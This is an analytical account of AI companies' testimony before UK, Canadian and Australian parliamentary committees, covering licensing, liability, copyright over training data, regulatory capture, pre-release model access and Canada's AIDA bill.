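Stability AI, a London company that releases its models openly, appeared at the first session, on 12 September 2023. IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere followed. Microsoft and Meta shared a panel on 14 November, and Google DeepMind appeared a week later with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Stability AI also sent written evidence. Anthropic and Nvidia are not on the committee's list of witnesses.

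Aleph Alpha sent its chief executive, and Google DeepMind sent Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research. Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI sent policy staff, who could explain their companies' positions well, but Meta's witness could not say what data Meta had used to train its models.

OpenAI gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee only written evidence. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that Stowell closed the November session with Microsoft and Meta by announcing that OpenAI would appear the following week. Three days after that session, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee notice that Anand (2023) quoted in a forum post on 20 November still listed OpenAI. The committee's event page for the following week's session, *21 November 2023* (2023), names only Google DeepMind, Aleph Alpha and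 the regulators.

The crisis is the obvious explanation, and it would be unfair to call this a refusal. But OpenAI's submission, dated 5 December, only answered four written questions, and the committee could not follow up in person. The committee cited the episode as a reason not to depend on voluntary agreements, writing that the technology leaders with whom a government makes deals "can change overnight".

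### Licensing, testing and risk

Owen Larter of Microsoft presented the committee with the plan that Brad Smith had presented to the Senate two months earlier. It would require licences for the most capable future models and for the data centres that support them. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that it had tested a model thoroughly, dealt with the risks it found and protected the model from theft.

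Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said he broadly agreed but questioned the licence. He thought only large companies could manage a system of advance approval. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, asked what the alternative would look like, and Sherman described a duty on companies to assess their models before release and document the results. She compared this to company accounts, which the government does not approve but which must follow a standard that others can check. Sherman said that was "exactly right" and that a regulator could "come behind" and look at the company's work.

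The two schemes differ most when a company gets its assessment wrong. Under Microsoft's, the regulator has a chance to notice the mistake before release, while under Meta's it may notice only afterwards. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot that the company can switch off, but much less so for a model that people have already downloaded. Meta's scheme was therefore weakest for its own products, since it was the largest company releasing downloadable models.

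The committee had asked OpenAI whether further regulation was needed and what it should look like. In its reply, OpenAI (2024) supported better measurement of dangerous capabilities, testing by independent experts before release, and coordination between countries. It did not mention licensing, the first rule Altman had proposed when Senator Kennedy asked him for suggestions in May. It said only that better tests would help policymakers decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations".

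The committee also asked OpenAI how credible catastrophic risk was and whether there were credible warning signs for the next generation of models. OpenAI described its safety work, including a new team called Preparedness, and said that the science of measuring such risks was "still nascent", but it did not estimate the risk or name any warning signs. The committee concluded that there were no agreed warning indicators and called this an "intelligence blind spot".

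The committee itself thought a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It considered fears for human survival exaggerated, and thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety" and away from commercial opportunity. At the Senate hearing in July 2023, by contrast, no witness or senator disputed Amodei's forecast. Stuart Russell testified to both, but the peers also heard from many witnesses who worried more about market power, bias or British competitiveness.

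The committee still recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would share the results with the government, which could suspend a release or order a recall. The committee thought it naive to rely on promises, partly because the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. But it also advised against "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs", because the technology was too new. Ministers would have needed a new law to force a company to hold back a model, so the two recommendations are compatible only if a short Act would have been enough.

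### Open models and liability

Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, had the clearest success of any company witness. He told the committee that weak competition policy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and asked the government to make open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective. The committee cited him and recommended that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective", which closed developers could also accept. It added that this did not mean favouring open models over closed ones.

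Sherman argued that open release let small firms and researchers use technology they could never afford to build. He gave the example of LLaMA, Meta's first large language model, which needed significant computing power until outside developers made a version that runs on a laptop. He also said that Meta was not dogmatic and had decided against releasing some of its voice generation technology openly. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology in general but wanted more safeguards for powerful models. Larter doubted that it would be appropriate to release next-generation models openly if they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

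Stowell asked what a company could do about a model that turned out to be unsafe, and whether it could recall the model like any other product. Sherman said it depended on the technology, that developers should think about safety before release, and that those who build on a model can filter its output. He did not say that Meta could recall LLaMA, and it could not have done so once people had copies on their own machines. Stowell was short of time and moved on. The committee proposed a power to make websites take down a dangerous model, which would slow its spread but would not remove existing copies.

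When Harding asked whether liability should lie with a model's developer or with the company that puts the model in a product, both companies wanted it to be shared. Sherman said every level of the chain, including users, had a role. Larter agreed, and stressed that developers should tell customers what a model can and cannot do. Microsoft added in its written evidence that developers could not reduce the risks of uses they knew little about.

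Their customers saw it differently. Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT feared that "we will be held accountable" for faults in a model when BT did not know what data it was trained on or how it had been tested. She said the uncertainty was already holding back adoption. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, pointed out that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He didn't think language models were directly comparable, but considered the problem "far too complex to transfer liability to the user".

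Sharing liability benefits the party with the most information, because everyone else has to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. The committee found that developers bear "some responsibility", declined to say how much, and recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, review the question.

### The claim that training without copyrighted work is impossible

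British law lets people copy works for computer analysis, called *text and data mining*, if the research is non-commercial, but commercial users generally need a licence. In 2022 the government's Intellectual Property Office proposed allowing mining for any purpose. The same Lords committee attacked the plan as a threat to the creative industries, which it valued at £108 billion, and ministers dropped it. They asked a working group of rightsholders and AI companies to agree a voluntary code by the summer of 2023. The group was still negotiating when the inquiry took evidence.

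In the best-known sentence of the inquiry, OpenAI argued in its submission that because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs and scraps of software code, "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

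OpenAI's claim that developers need copyrighted material is probably true, but it does not show that they need to use it without permission. OpenAI's submission listed material licensed from third parties among its three main sources of data, and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. The dispute was over whether developers could get permission for enough material at a price they could pay. That is plainly possible for a newspaper archive with a single owner, but much harder for millions of forum posts whose authors nobody can trace. OpenAI would have had a stronger case if it had distinguished between these two kinds of material.

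The companies also argued that they were doing nothing illegal. OpenAI believed that copyright law "does not forbid training" but did not say which country's law it meant. Stability AI relied on fair use, an American doctrine. Microsoft argued that copyright protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself, so mining works that anyone can lawfully read should not need a licence. In the September transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Brooks said that models do not store the text they are trained on but build a body of knowledge from it.

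Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel University London, answered that copyright law covers storing a work electronically, and that the exceptions for temporary copies are too narrow to cover training. She also rejected the comparison with a person reading a book, because training is commercial. In her view, the law should depend on a company's reasons for copying rather than its technical method.

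### How the peers questioned Meta and Microsoft about payment

Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat, pressed Sherman and Larter on copyright harder than any senator had pressed Altman. He suggested that a company training a model for profit clearly needed a licence under British law. Sherman replied that he was not a copyright expert. Asked whether Meta had used copyrighted data, he said he was "not the right person" to answer. Asked whether Meta should pay for such data, he said he was cautious about making companies negotiate with each owner separately, or pay for material that had no "economic value" to them.

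Foster asked Larter three times about paying creators, but Larter never said whether Microsoft thought they should be paid. Larter talked instead about how models learn, exceptions for data mining in the EU, Japan and other countries, and Microsoft's promise to cover the legal costs of customers whose use of its AI assistants led to a copyright claim. Foster welcomed the promise but said it concerned what a model produces, while he was asking about how companies create one.

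He did make one good argument: if data became hard to obtain, only very large companies could afford to train models. Fifteen minutes earlier, Meta had used almost the same argument against Microsoft's proposed licence for models. Both companies cited the effect on small competitors when opposing a burden they did not want to bear themselves.

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour peer and author, said he had to negotiate and pay whenever he quoted other people's work in his books. He accepted that models need a lot of text and even hoped developers had used his, but he thought there was "common decency involved as much as anything else".

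### The rightsholders' evidence

Publishers and authors said developers had taken their work when they could have bought it. The Financial Times told the committee there were legal routes to its content "which the developers … have chosen not to take". Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said developers were infringing copyright on "an absolutely massive scale" and had used Books3, a collection of pirated books. The Guardian Media Group and DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, warned that AI tools built on their journalism could destroy the business that pays for it.

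They disagreed with the companies most sharply over who should have to act first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha favoured letting owners opt out. Website owners can already publish a file to ask automated programs, called crawlers, not to collect their pages. Sherman cited this as one tool that could help, and said assessing each piece of content separately was not feasible at such a scale.

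Getty Images, a picture agency, replied that copyright requires permission in advance. Publishers' Licensing Services pointed out that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, so an opt-out may come too late. DMG Media objected that publishers would find an opt-out hard to use. They depend on search engines for readers and cannot always tell whether a crawler is collecting pages for search or for AI training, so they were reluctant to block crawlers from some big companies.

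Organisations disagreed about whether licensing could work at scale. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells collective licences, said a practical system already existed, and some businesses reportedly offer access to trillions of words. The IP Federation, whose members are large companies in many industries, thought licensing was "not feasible for large scale AI". Google DeepMind said it would be technically "challenging" to let copyright owners check whether a model had used their work. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that the companies had designed the product and should have built in proper record-keeping from the start.

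### The committee's finding and the government's reply

The committee sided with the rightsholders on principle but did not decide whether the companies' use of their work was legal. It considered it unfair for companies to use people's work commercially "without permission or compensation" and gain vast rewards. It wanted the government to say whether existing law protected rightsholders well enough, and to prepare legislation if the working group had not agreed a code by spring 2024. It also wanted rightsholders to be able to check training data, and companies to declare what their crawlers are for.

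Sherman had estimated that the courts would need "a decade or more", and gave this as a reason to update the law for developers' benefit. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, later told the committee that the government was waiting for the courts. The committee used Sherman's estimate to argue that ministers "cannot sit on [their] hands for the next decade", because by then the practice would have become normal.

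The working group failed within days of the report. The Copyright Licensing Agency called it disappointing that the two sides could not agree a code, but welcomed the government's promise of more transparency from developers. The UK government's full response, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), followed on 2 May. The committee condemned the government's inaction, Computing reported in *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*. Three weeks after the response, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election, which his party lost.

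### Copyright policy under Labour

The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024. Lord Vallance, the science minister in the new Labour government, replied to the debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). As the previous government's chief scientific adviser, he had written a review in 2023 that recommended clarifying the law to allow data mining. Larter had cited that review to the committee in support of Microsoft's position.

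In December the government opened a consultation. Its preferred option was to let companies mine copyrighted works for commercial purposes unless the owner opted out, and to make developers more transparent about their data. This was close to what OpenAI had supported a year earlier, when it called itself an industry leader in letting creators opt out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), dated 2 April, instead asked for a broad exception for data mining and warned that opt-out systems were hard to put into practice. On the same day, OpenAI wrote to the House of Commons science committee in reply to a letter from its chair about the consultation. Creators thought the government's plan was too permissive, and only about 3 per cent of those who answered the online questionnaire supported it.

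The Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament, dealt mainly with matters such as digital identity and the sharing of public data. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, proposed amendments that would have required AI developers to reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it each time.

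Kidron's side eventually conceded, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without a duty of transparency. It requires the government to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment of its options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI. The committee had asked ministers to publish their view by early 2024.

The courts did not settle whether training requires a licence either. Getty had sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, but dropped its central claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy, since it does not store the pictures. Brooks had given the committee a similar description of language models. The committee had warned that judges might decide such cases on narrow grounds, and Camrose had told it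 how easily a company could train a model in another country. Even if Parliament required a licence for training, developers could avoid the requirement by training abroad unless the law also covered models sold in the UK.

In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and did not plan to change the law until it was confident that a change would help both industries. This left the companies without their exception and the rightsholders without payment or a right to see what developers had used. In practice the delay favours the companies, because they already have the data.

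### Regulatory capture and the shortage of expertise

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture in the existing British government "real and growing", whereas US senators had mentioned capture mostly as an objection to a future agency. Lobbying was one cause, but officials who do not understand the technology may also come to rely on a small group of private experts and adopt their view of the problem without anyone intending it.

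The committee asked ten regulators about their staff. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased AI systems, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The central government team meant to support all the regulators had 23 people, and in November 2023 regulators told the committee that they did not know how the team would work.

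Some of the warnings about regulatory capture came from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, an American firm that invests in AI start-ups, wrote that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge was more independent, although his professorship is named after DeepMind. He told the committee that big companies wanted closed systems because they did not want competitors to disrupt them, and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

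The committee wanted more secondments from industry, along with protections against industry influence. It also wanted officials to measure how each new policy affects competition, arrange for people to argue against their proposals, improve their own technical training, and publish draft standards for consultation. These measures are useful, but a department can adopt all of them and still have nobody who can tell whether a company's test results are sound. When asked what his department was doing about capture, Camrose did not suggest any stronger protections.

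The committee was also concerned about conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whom the government chose to lead its AI taskforce, had invested in companies in the field he would oversee. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built AI models or tested their safety. The committee praised his public service and found no sign that his investments had affected policy. But the government had set no deadline for publicly confirming the sales, and the committee proposed that for such appointments, confirmation should come within six months.

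The committee also had to manage this problem. It visited Google in December 2023, while it was still considering what to recommend. Its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, worked for the Alan Turing Institute, which was giving evidence. He agreed not to pass on information about the inquiry. The committee disclosed the visit and Wooldridge's position in the appendices to its report.

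### The Commons science committee and access to unreleased models

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google were among the companies that gave evidence. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, came out on 31 August 2023. It set out twelve challenges for any system of AI governance, including bias, privacy, copyright, liability, open-source models and risks to human survival. The committee urged the government to introduce a narrow AI bill that autumn, but the government did not.

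In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models "for research and safety purposes". At the summit he held at Bletchley Park in November, companies and governments agreed to cooperate on testing, and Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share. The committee now had something more definite to examine. A week after the summit it questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the event, and in December it questioned the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

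By May 2024 the committee had learned that the institute could not access some developers' models to test them before release, which was supposed to be a main part of its work (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs called this a "major concern" (Research Professional News, *MPs express "major concern" that institute cannot access developers' future AI models*), though they praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models (UKAuthority, *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*). He and his colleagues wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

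The companies could dispute that they had broken a promise, because "early access" did not specify how long before release, which version of the model, or whether government testers could work without the safeguards that ordinary users face. A company could let officials try a finished product a few days early and say it had kept its word. Governments had accepted this vagueness in return for an announcement. Naming companies would have embarrassed them, but it would have worked better if the companies had first agreed in writing to exactly what access they would give.

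The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its findings in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024, during the election campaign. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee still supported leaving AI to existing regulators, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if those regulators lacked the powers they needed. The government published its reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months later.

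By then access had improved. Anthropic had let the institute test a new version of Claude before release, and OpenAI did the same with its o1 model in December 2024. Both did so voluntarily. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill and is unlikely to criticise them as freely as a regulator that could insist on access.

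### The human rights inquiry

In July 2025 a third committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, took up AI, asking whether British law protected people's rights against harm from the technology. The committee, which has members from both Houses, heard from Google, and in January 2026 from smaller organisations including LawZero, the non-profit laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio. Microsoft and Meta appeared at its last public session on 25 February 2026. The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, opened that session by noting that a researcher had just resigned from OpenAI with a public warning that ChatGPT could manipulate people (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

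Meta again sent Sherman, who called the government's plan for AI "in some ways a global model", mainly because it relied on regulators who already knew their industries. He also praised the AI Security Institute. When Alton asked whether any country was doing exactly the right thing on human rights, Sherman could not name one. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said the UK had made "a sensible start" and asked for proportionate, risk-based regulation. Her opening answer did not repeat Larter's 2023 request for licences.

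Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether he had a right to know when AI had made a decision that affected him. Badanes said he did if AI had materially shaped an outcome that affected his rights, such as a job decision. Sherman said Meta makes it clear when people are talking to a chatbot. He was less definite about the AI that chooses what people see on Facebook, which Meta explains to users who look for an explanation. Both companies put hidden marks in AI-generated images, but Badanes admitted that people can tamper with these and recommended using several kinds of label together.

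Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee and was attending as a guest, asked what Meta's responsibilities were for the output of its AI and for its effects. Sherman spoke of "an immense responsibility that we feel as a company" and described Meta's safety work. Onwurah summed this up by saying that Meta saw itself as responsible for both, and he did not object. But he had not said that Meta would accept legal liability for failures, which in 2023 he had wanted it to share with deployers and users.

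Badanes said that "responsibility follows meaningful control". This is a better principle because a court could apply it. Microsoft would be responsible for the design of its own products, and its customers would be responsible for much of the rest.

A few weeks earlier the committee had warned that British regulation was struggling to keep up with the harm AI was doing. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that several regulators had told the committee they lacked money more than legal powers. The Lords committee had found the same weakness in 2023. This weakness gives companies a good reason to praise a system that leaves AI to existing regulators, since a regulator without specialists will rarely challenge them.

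### The promised law on frontier AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, committed ministers to finding "the appropriate legislation" but did not list a bill. Ministers originally meant to turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and make the institute independent of government. That would have dealt with the problem Clark's committee had found two months before the speech.

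The government repeatedly delayed the bill. In early 2025 the new Trump administration made clear that it disliked foreign regulation of American AI companies, and British ministers were trying to attract investment from the same firms. Ministers then considered a broader bill that would also settle the copyright dispute, tying a fairly narrow safety measure to the most contentious question in British AI policy. MPs continued to raise the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but it took place in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where MPs cannot vote on the subject of a debate.

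As of December 2026, more than two years after the King's Speech, the government has not published a bill, so companies have no specific duties to accept or oppose. In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking whether developers should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, although the Lords committee had said in February 2024 that they should not.

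## AI companies before the parliaments of Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia get most of their advanced AI from American companies. Canada has one well-known developer of large models, Cohere, and an unusually strong research community, but neither country's legislators could stop a foreign company from building a frontier model. They could only set the terms for selling the model to some 41 million Canadians or 27 million Australians, and a company that disliked those terms could choose not to sell there.

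### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Part of the bill rewrote privacy law. Another part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of the House of Commons industry committee, complained that the act's drafters had set penalties for something they could not define.

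By early 2024 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses in a schedule the government could extend, added duties for general-purpose systems, and separated developers' duties from those of businesses that deploy their systems. On 7 February the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology questioned Amazon's cloud computing arm, Google, Meta and Microsoft together for two hours. Its *Evidence, Number 109* (2024) records all four companies telling Perkins that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted them before the government introduced the bill. All four had since lobbied for changes.

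### What the companies wanted to narrow

Amazon's witness, Nicole Foster, called the definition of "high impact" "too ambiguous". The schedule included AI used by police officers, and she asked whether that would cover autocorrect on a traffic ticket. Google and Meta wanted the law to apply only where a system could cause material harm. Jeanette Patell of Google fairly criticized the bill for counting psychological and economic harm without setting a threshold for how serious it had to be.

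Meta objected most to including systems that moderate or rank online content. Rachel Curran, its head of public policy in Canada and a former policy director to Prime Minister Stephen Harper, said the government should deal with content in its planned online harms bill and not "through the back door". When Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether Meta already chose what people see, she said it did.

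Amanda Craig of Microsoft warned that the clause on general-purpose systems would impose the same requirements on a restaurant chain's stock-management software as on facial recognition. But she also described the clause as covering technology with many different uses, which doesn't obviously include a program that only tracks a restaurant's food. Curran wanted the duties to match work by the G7 and the OECD and the voluntary promises that companies had made to the White House, yet she told Garon that self-regulation was not the right approach.

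All four companies objected to the penalties, which for the worst offences were criminal and could reach 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked whether any other AI law had such a fine, and none of the witnesses could name one. EU negotiators had agreed two months earlier on fines of up to 7 per cent for the most serious breaches of the AI Act. Craig made a stronger objection when he stressed that AIDA's penalties were criminal. Curran also said that letting a commissioner audit companies and reach their data remotely was "unprecedented in liberal democracies". No committee member corrected this claim or the witnesses' response about fines, although the EU text, which member states had endorsed five days before, lets regulators examine the training data of high-risk systems, remotely where appropriate.

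Microsoft's position had changed since its executives asked legislators in Washington and London to license the most capable models. Craig did not mention licences in Ottawa. When Perkins asked whether the bill should let the government regulate models by computing power, Craig's colleague John Weigelt advised against it because small models were improving quickly. He preferred to assess models by what they can do, as Altman had in 2023.

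### Bengio and the other outside witnesses

Yoshua Bengio had spoken to the committee two days earlier, with two law professors and the head of Canada's national AI research strategy. He said that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). Bengio co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI, which had discussed the bill.

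Bengio expected that writing and enforcing the regulations would take about two years, so he wanted some duties to apply immediately. Developers of the most capable systems would register them with the government and report their safety measures and test results. A regulator would use those reports to set conditions for future permits. He suggested starting with the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, which the regulator could later change. He also wanted the law to list threats to national security as high-impact, and to require developers to show that a system was safe before they had finished training it.

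Foster told Garon that a registry would not be effective, because the only way to know whether a model suits a particular use is to test it in that use. That is true for a bank choosing a chatbot, but Bengio's registry was meant to tell the government who was building dangerous capabilities and what they had done about those capabilities.

Perkins had asked Bengio about a seafood company in his constituency that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Perkins feared that the general-purpose rules would cover it. Bengio answered that general-purpose systems were potentially the most dangerous and their harms the hardest to predict, while a system limited to one subject was much safer. He thought stricter rules for general-purpose systems would encourage companies to build specialised ones.

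Perkins had a better objection to passing an imperfect law. He said Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a subject, and he did not want to give officials unlimited discretion in the meantime. Vis doubted that the industry department could administer the law, given the government's trouble running its own payroll. Bengio's plan depends on a capable regulator, and Elissa Strome, who ran the research strategy, gave the best answer that day. She suggested bringing in experts from universities and companies, though hiring from companies risks regulatory capture.

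The two law professors wanted to widen parts of the bill that the companies wanted to narrow. Ignacio Cofone of McGill University said AIDA recognised harm only to individuals. Someone turned down by a biased hiring system can rarely prove that bias was the reason, even when the pattern across a group is clear. A threshold of material harm to an individual would have made such cases even harder. Cofone also wanted people to be able to sue, as Hawley did in the US Senate. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal wanted the AI commissioner to be independent of the industry department, which also funds AI. Curran agreed with Vis that the commissioner should report to Parliament.

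Campaigners had criticised the bill too. Perkins recalled that Jim Balsillie, a digital rights campaigner and former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, had raised group harms early in the study. The actors' union ACTRA had taken its concerns about AI to Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party. The Liberal member Tony Van Bynen said some witnesses had told the committee to scrap the bill and start again.

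Champagne's amendments gave the companies one clear success, the separation of developers' duties from deployers', which Foster thought reflected Amazon's comments. On most other points he had moved towards the critics, by covering general-purpose systems and content ranking, requiring labels on AI-generated material and giving the commissioner somewhat more independence. He had not adopted Bengio's compute threshold. Curran said she preferred the original bill because it left Canada free to follow international rules as they developed. That bill would also have left the hardest questions to regulations, on which Meta could lobby again.

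### What questioning added in Ottawa

Masse asked about penalties the companies had paid abroad, such as Facebook's $5 billion privacy fine in the United States in 2019, and whether Canadians had suffered the same violations and received any compensation. Curran did not know and promised to find out. Foster said she represented Amazon's cloud business, not Amazon, and Craig did not have the information. Only Google's privacy lawyer, Will DeVries, addressed a specific case, saying he was not aware of the settlement over private browsing applying outside the United States, although Google had changed the product everywhere.

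Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked whether the companies had adopted the government's voluntary code for generative AI, and none had. Curran said Meta had asked to join and been told the code was only for Canadian companies. The others cited American or G7 commitments.

Curran said that Craig was "being very diplomatic" and that AIDA went well beyond the EU's AI Act. She said Meta could afford to comply, but when asked whether AIDA might keep some products out of Canada, she answered "Maybe." IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* described the moment as "like a mask dropped". Her answer was vaguer than the headline, but members had reason to take it seriously because Meta had removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada the previous August rather than pay publishers under a new law.

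Near the end, Garon said he was confused because the companies all wanted regulation, some of them quickly, but found this bill inadequate and suggested changing half a dozen other laws instead. He asked whether this was "a rather clever way" of saying they wanted none. Foster denied it. He then asked the companies for a written list of every law they thought Parliament should change, which she called "a significant undertaking". Foster made a serious argument that health and financial regulators understand the risks in their own fields better than a new AI commissioner could. But she had also called a single law for all uses of AI "a bit of a fool's errand", so no amendment was likely to satisfy her.

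### What replaced Bill C-27

The committee was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had the governor general prorogue Parliament. This ended the session, and the unfinished bill died. The companies had asked for amendments and delay, but the bill also died because the government had combined AI rules with a contested privacy law and then run out of time.

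Mark Carney's government has split the subject across separate measures instead of reviving AIDA. Within two weeks in June 2026, it announced an AI strategy, a social media bill and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The strategy focused on jobs, sovereignty and getting businesses to use AI. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found little in it about safety.

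The social media bill, C-34, comes closest to regulating AI companies. According to the Government of Canada (2026), it would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reported that the commission could issue binding orders and fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, and would also oversee private-sector privacy.

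This is roughly the kind of law Curran had said should deal with online content, though it came more than two years later and includes a regulator. It focuses on online harm, whereas Bengio wanted developers to prove that their most capable models were safe. It also does not replace AIDA's rules for a bank's mortgage software or an employer's hiring system.

Perkins's complaint about AIDA has also come up with C-34, which leaves dozens of issues to regulations. Government members defended this approach, and one claimed that a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages, according to Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Geist repeated his concern about the reliance on regulations to the Commons heritage committee (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026), which was still holding hearings in early December 2026. Marc Miller,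 the minister responsible, told the committee that online hate had consequences such as suicide and the massacre at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### The Australian Senate asks about training data

Australia had no AI bill, but in March 2024 its Senate set up a select committee to study the opportunities and effects of AI, and later extended the committee's deadline from September to November, according to the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair.

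Meta's global privacy policy director, Melinda Claybaugh, appeared on 11 September. Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. "We have not done that," she replied, according to YourLifeChoices' *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public data*. Shoebridge immediately countered that Meta had taken every photo and text people had shared publicly on Facebook or Instagram since 2007, unless they had deliberately made their posts private. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* reported that Claybaugh confirmed this.

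The oldest posts in Meta's AI data date from 2007, which is not when the training began, although some news outlets wrote that Meta had been collecting data for AI since that year. Claybaugh said Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18. However, Muscat (2024) reported in *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data* that Meta could have used pictures of children that adults had posted.

Senators then asked why Australians could not opt out of AI training on their posts as Europeans could. According to Brookes in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*, Meta's representatives said that no Australian law required an opt-out. They also acknowledged that people were not reading the 20,000-word privacy policy that described the training. Lazzaro (2024), in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it*, took the first answer to mean that Meta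 would offer the choice only if the law required it. That is a fair reading, since Meta had already built an opt-out for Europe and chose not to extend it to Australia, though Claybaugh may not have put it so bluntly.

Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, noted in RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials* that reports of the practice had already appeared in June. At the hearing, the company first denied it, then confirmed it on the parliamentary record when Shoebridge pressed the point.

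In Ottawa, the companies used their prepared statements to identify the clauses they disliked. This was useful to anyone drafting amendments, but members learned very little about what the companies were doing. Masse asked factual questions too, but the witnesses mostly apologized because the questions were outside their jobs. In Australia, Sheldon and Shoebridge asked a privacy director about privacy, which was within the witness's job.

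Despite repeated questions, Amazon would not tell the Australian committee how it used recordings from Alexa speakers, or data from Kindle and Audible, to train AI. Google also would not say which user data it had used. The committee criticised the companies' evasiveness, and Sheldon compared listening to Amazon, Google and Meta to watching a cheap magic trick.

### The committee's recommendations

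The final report, tabled in November 2024, ran to 222 pages and made 13 recommendations. Two Coalition senators dissented, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* quotes the main recommendation as "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk uses of AI. The law would define high-risk uses by general principles and include a list of examples that the government could extend.

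The Australian Senate committee wanted that list to include general-purpose models, whatever customers used them for. Meta had argued in Ottawa against treating such models this way. The committee also wanted developers to license and pay for copyrighted work. In *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI*, the International Publishers Association welcomed the report's description of unlicensed training as "unprecedented theft".

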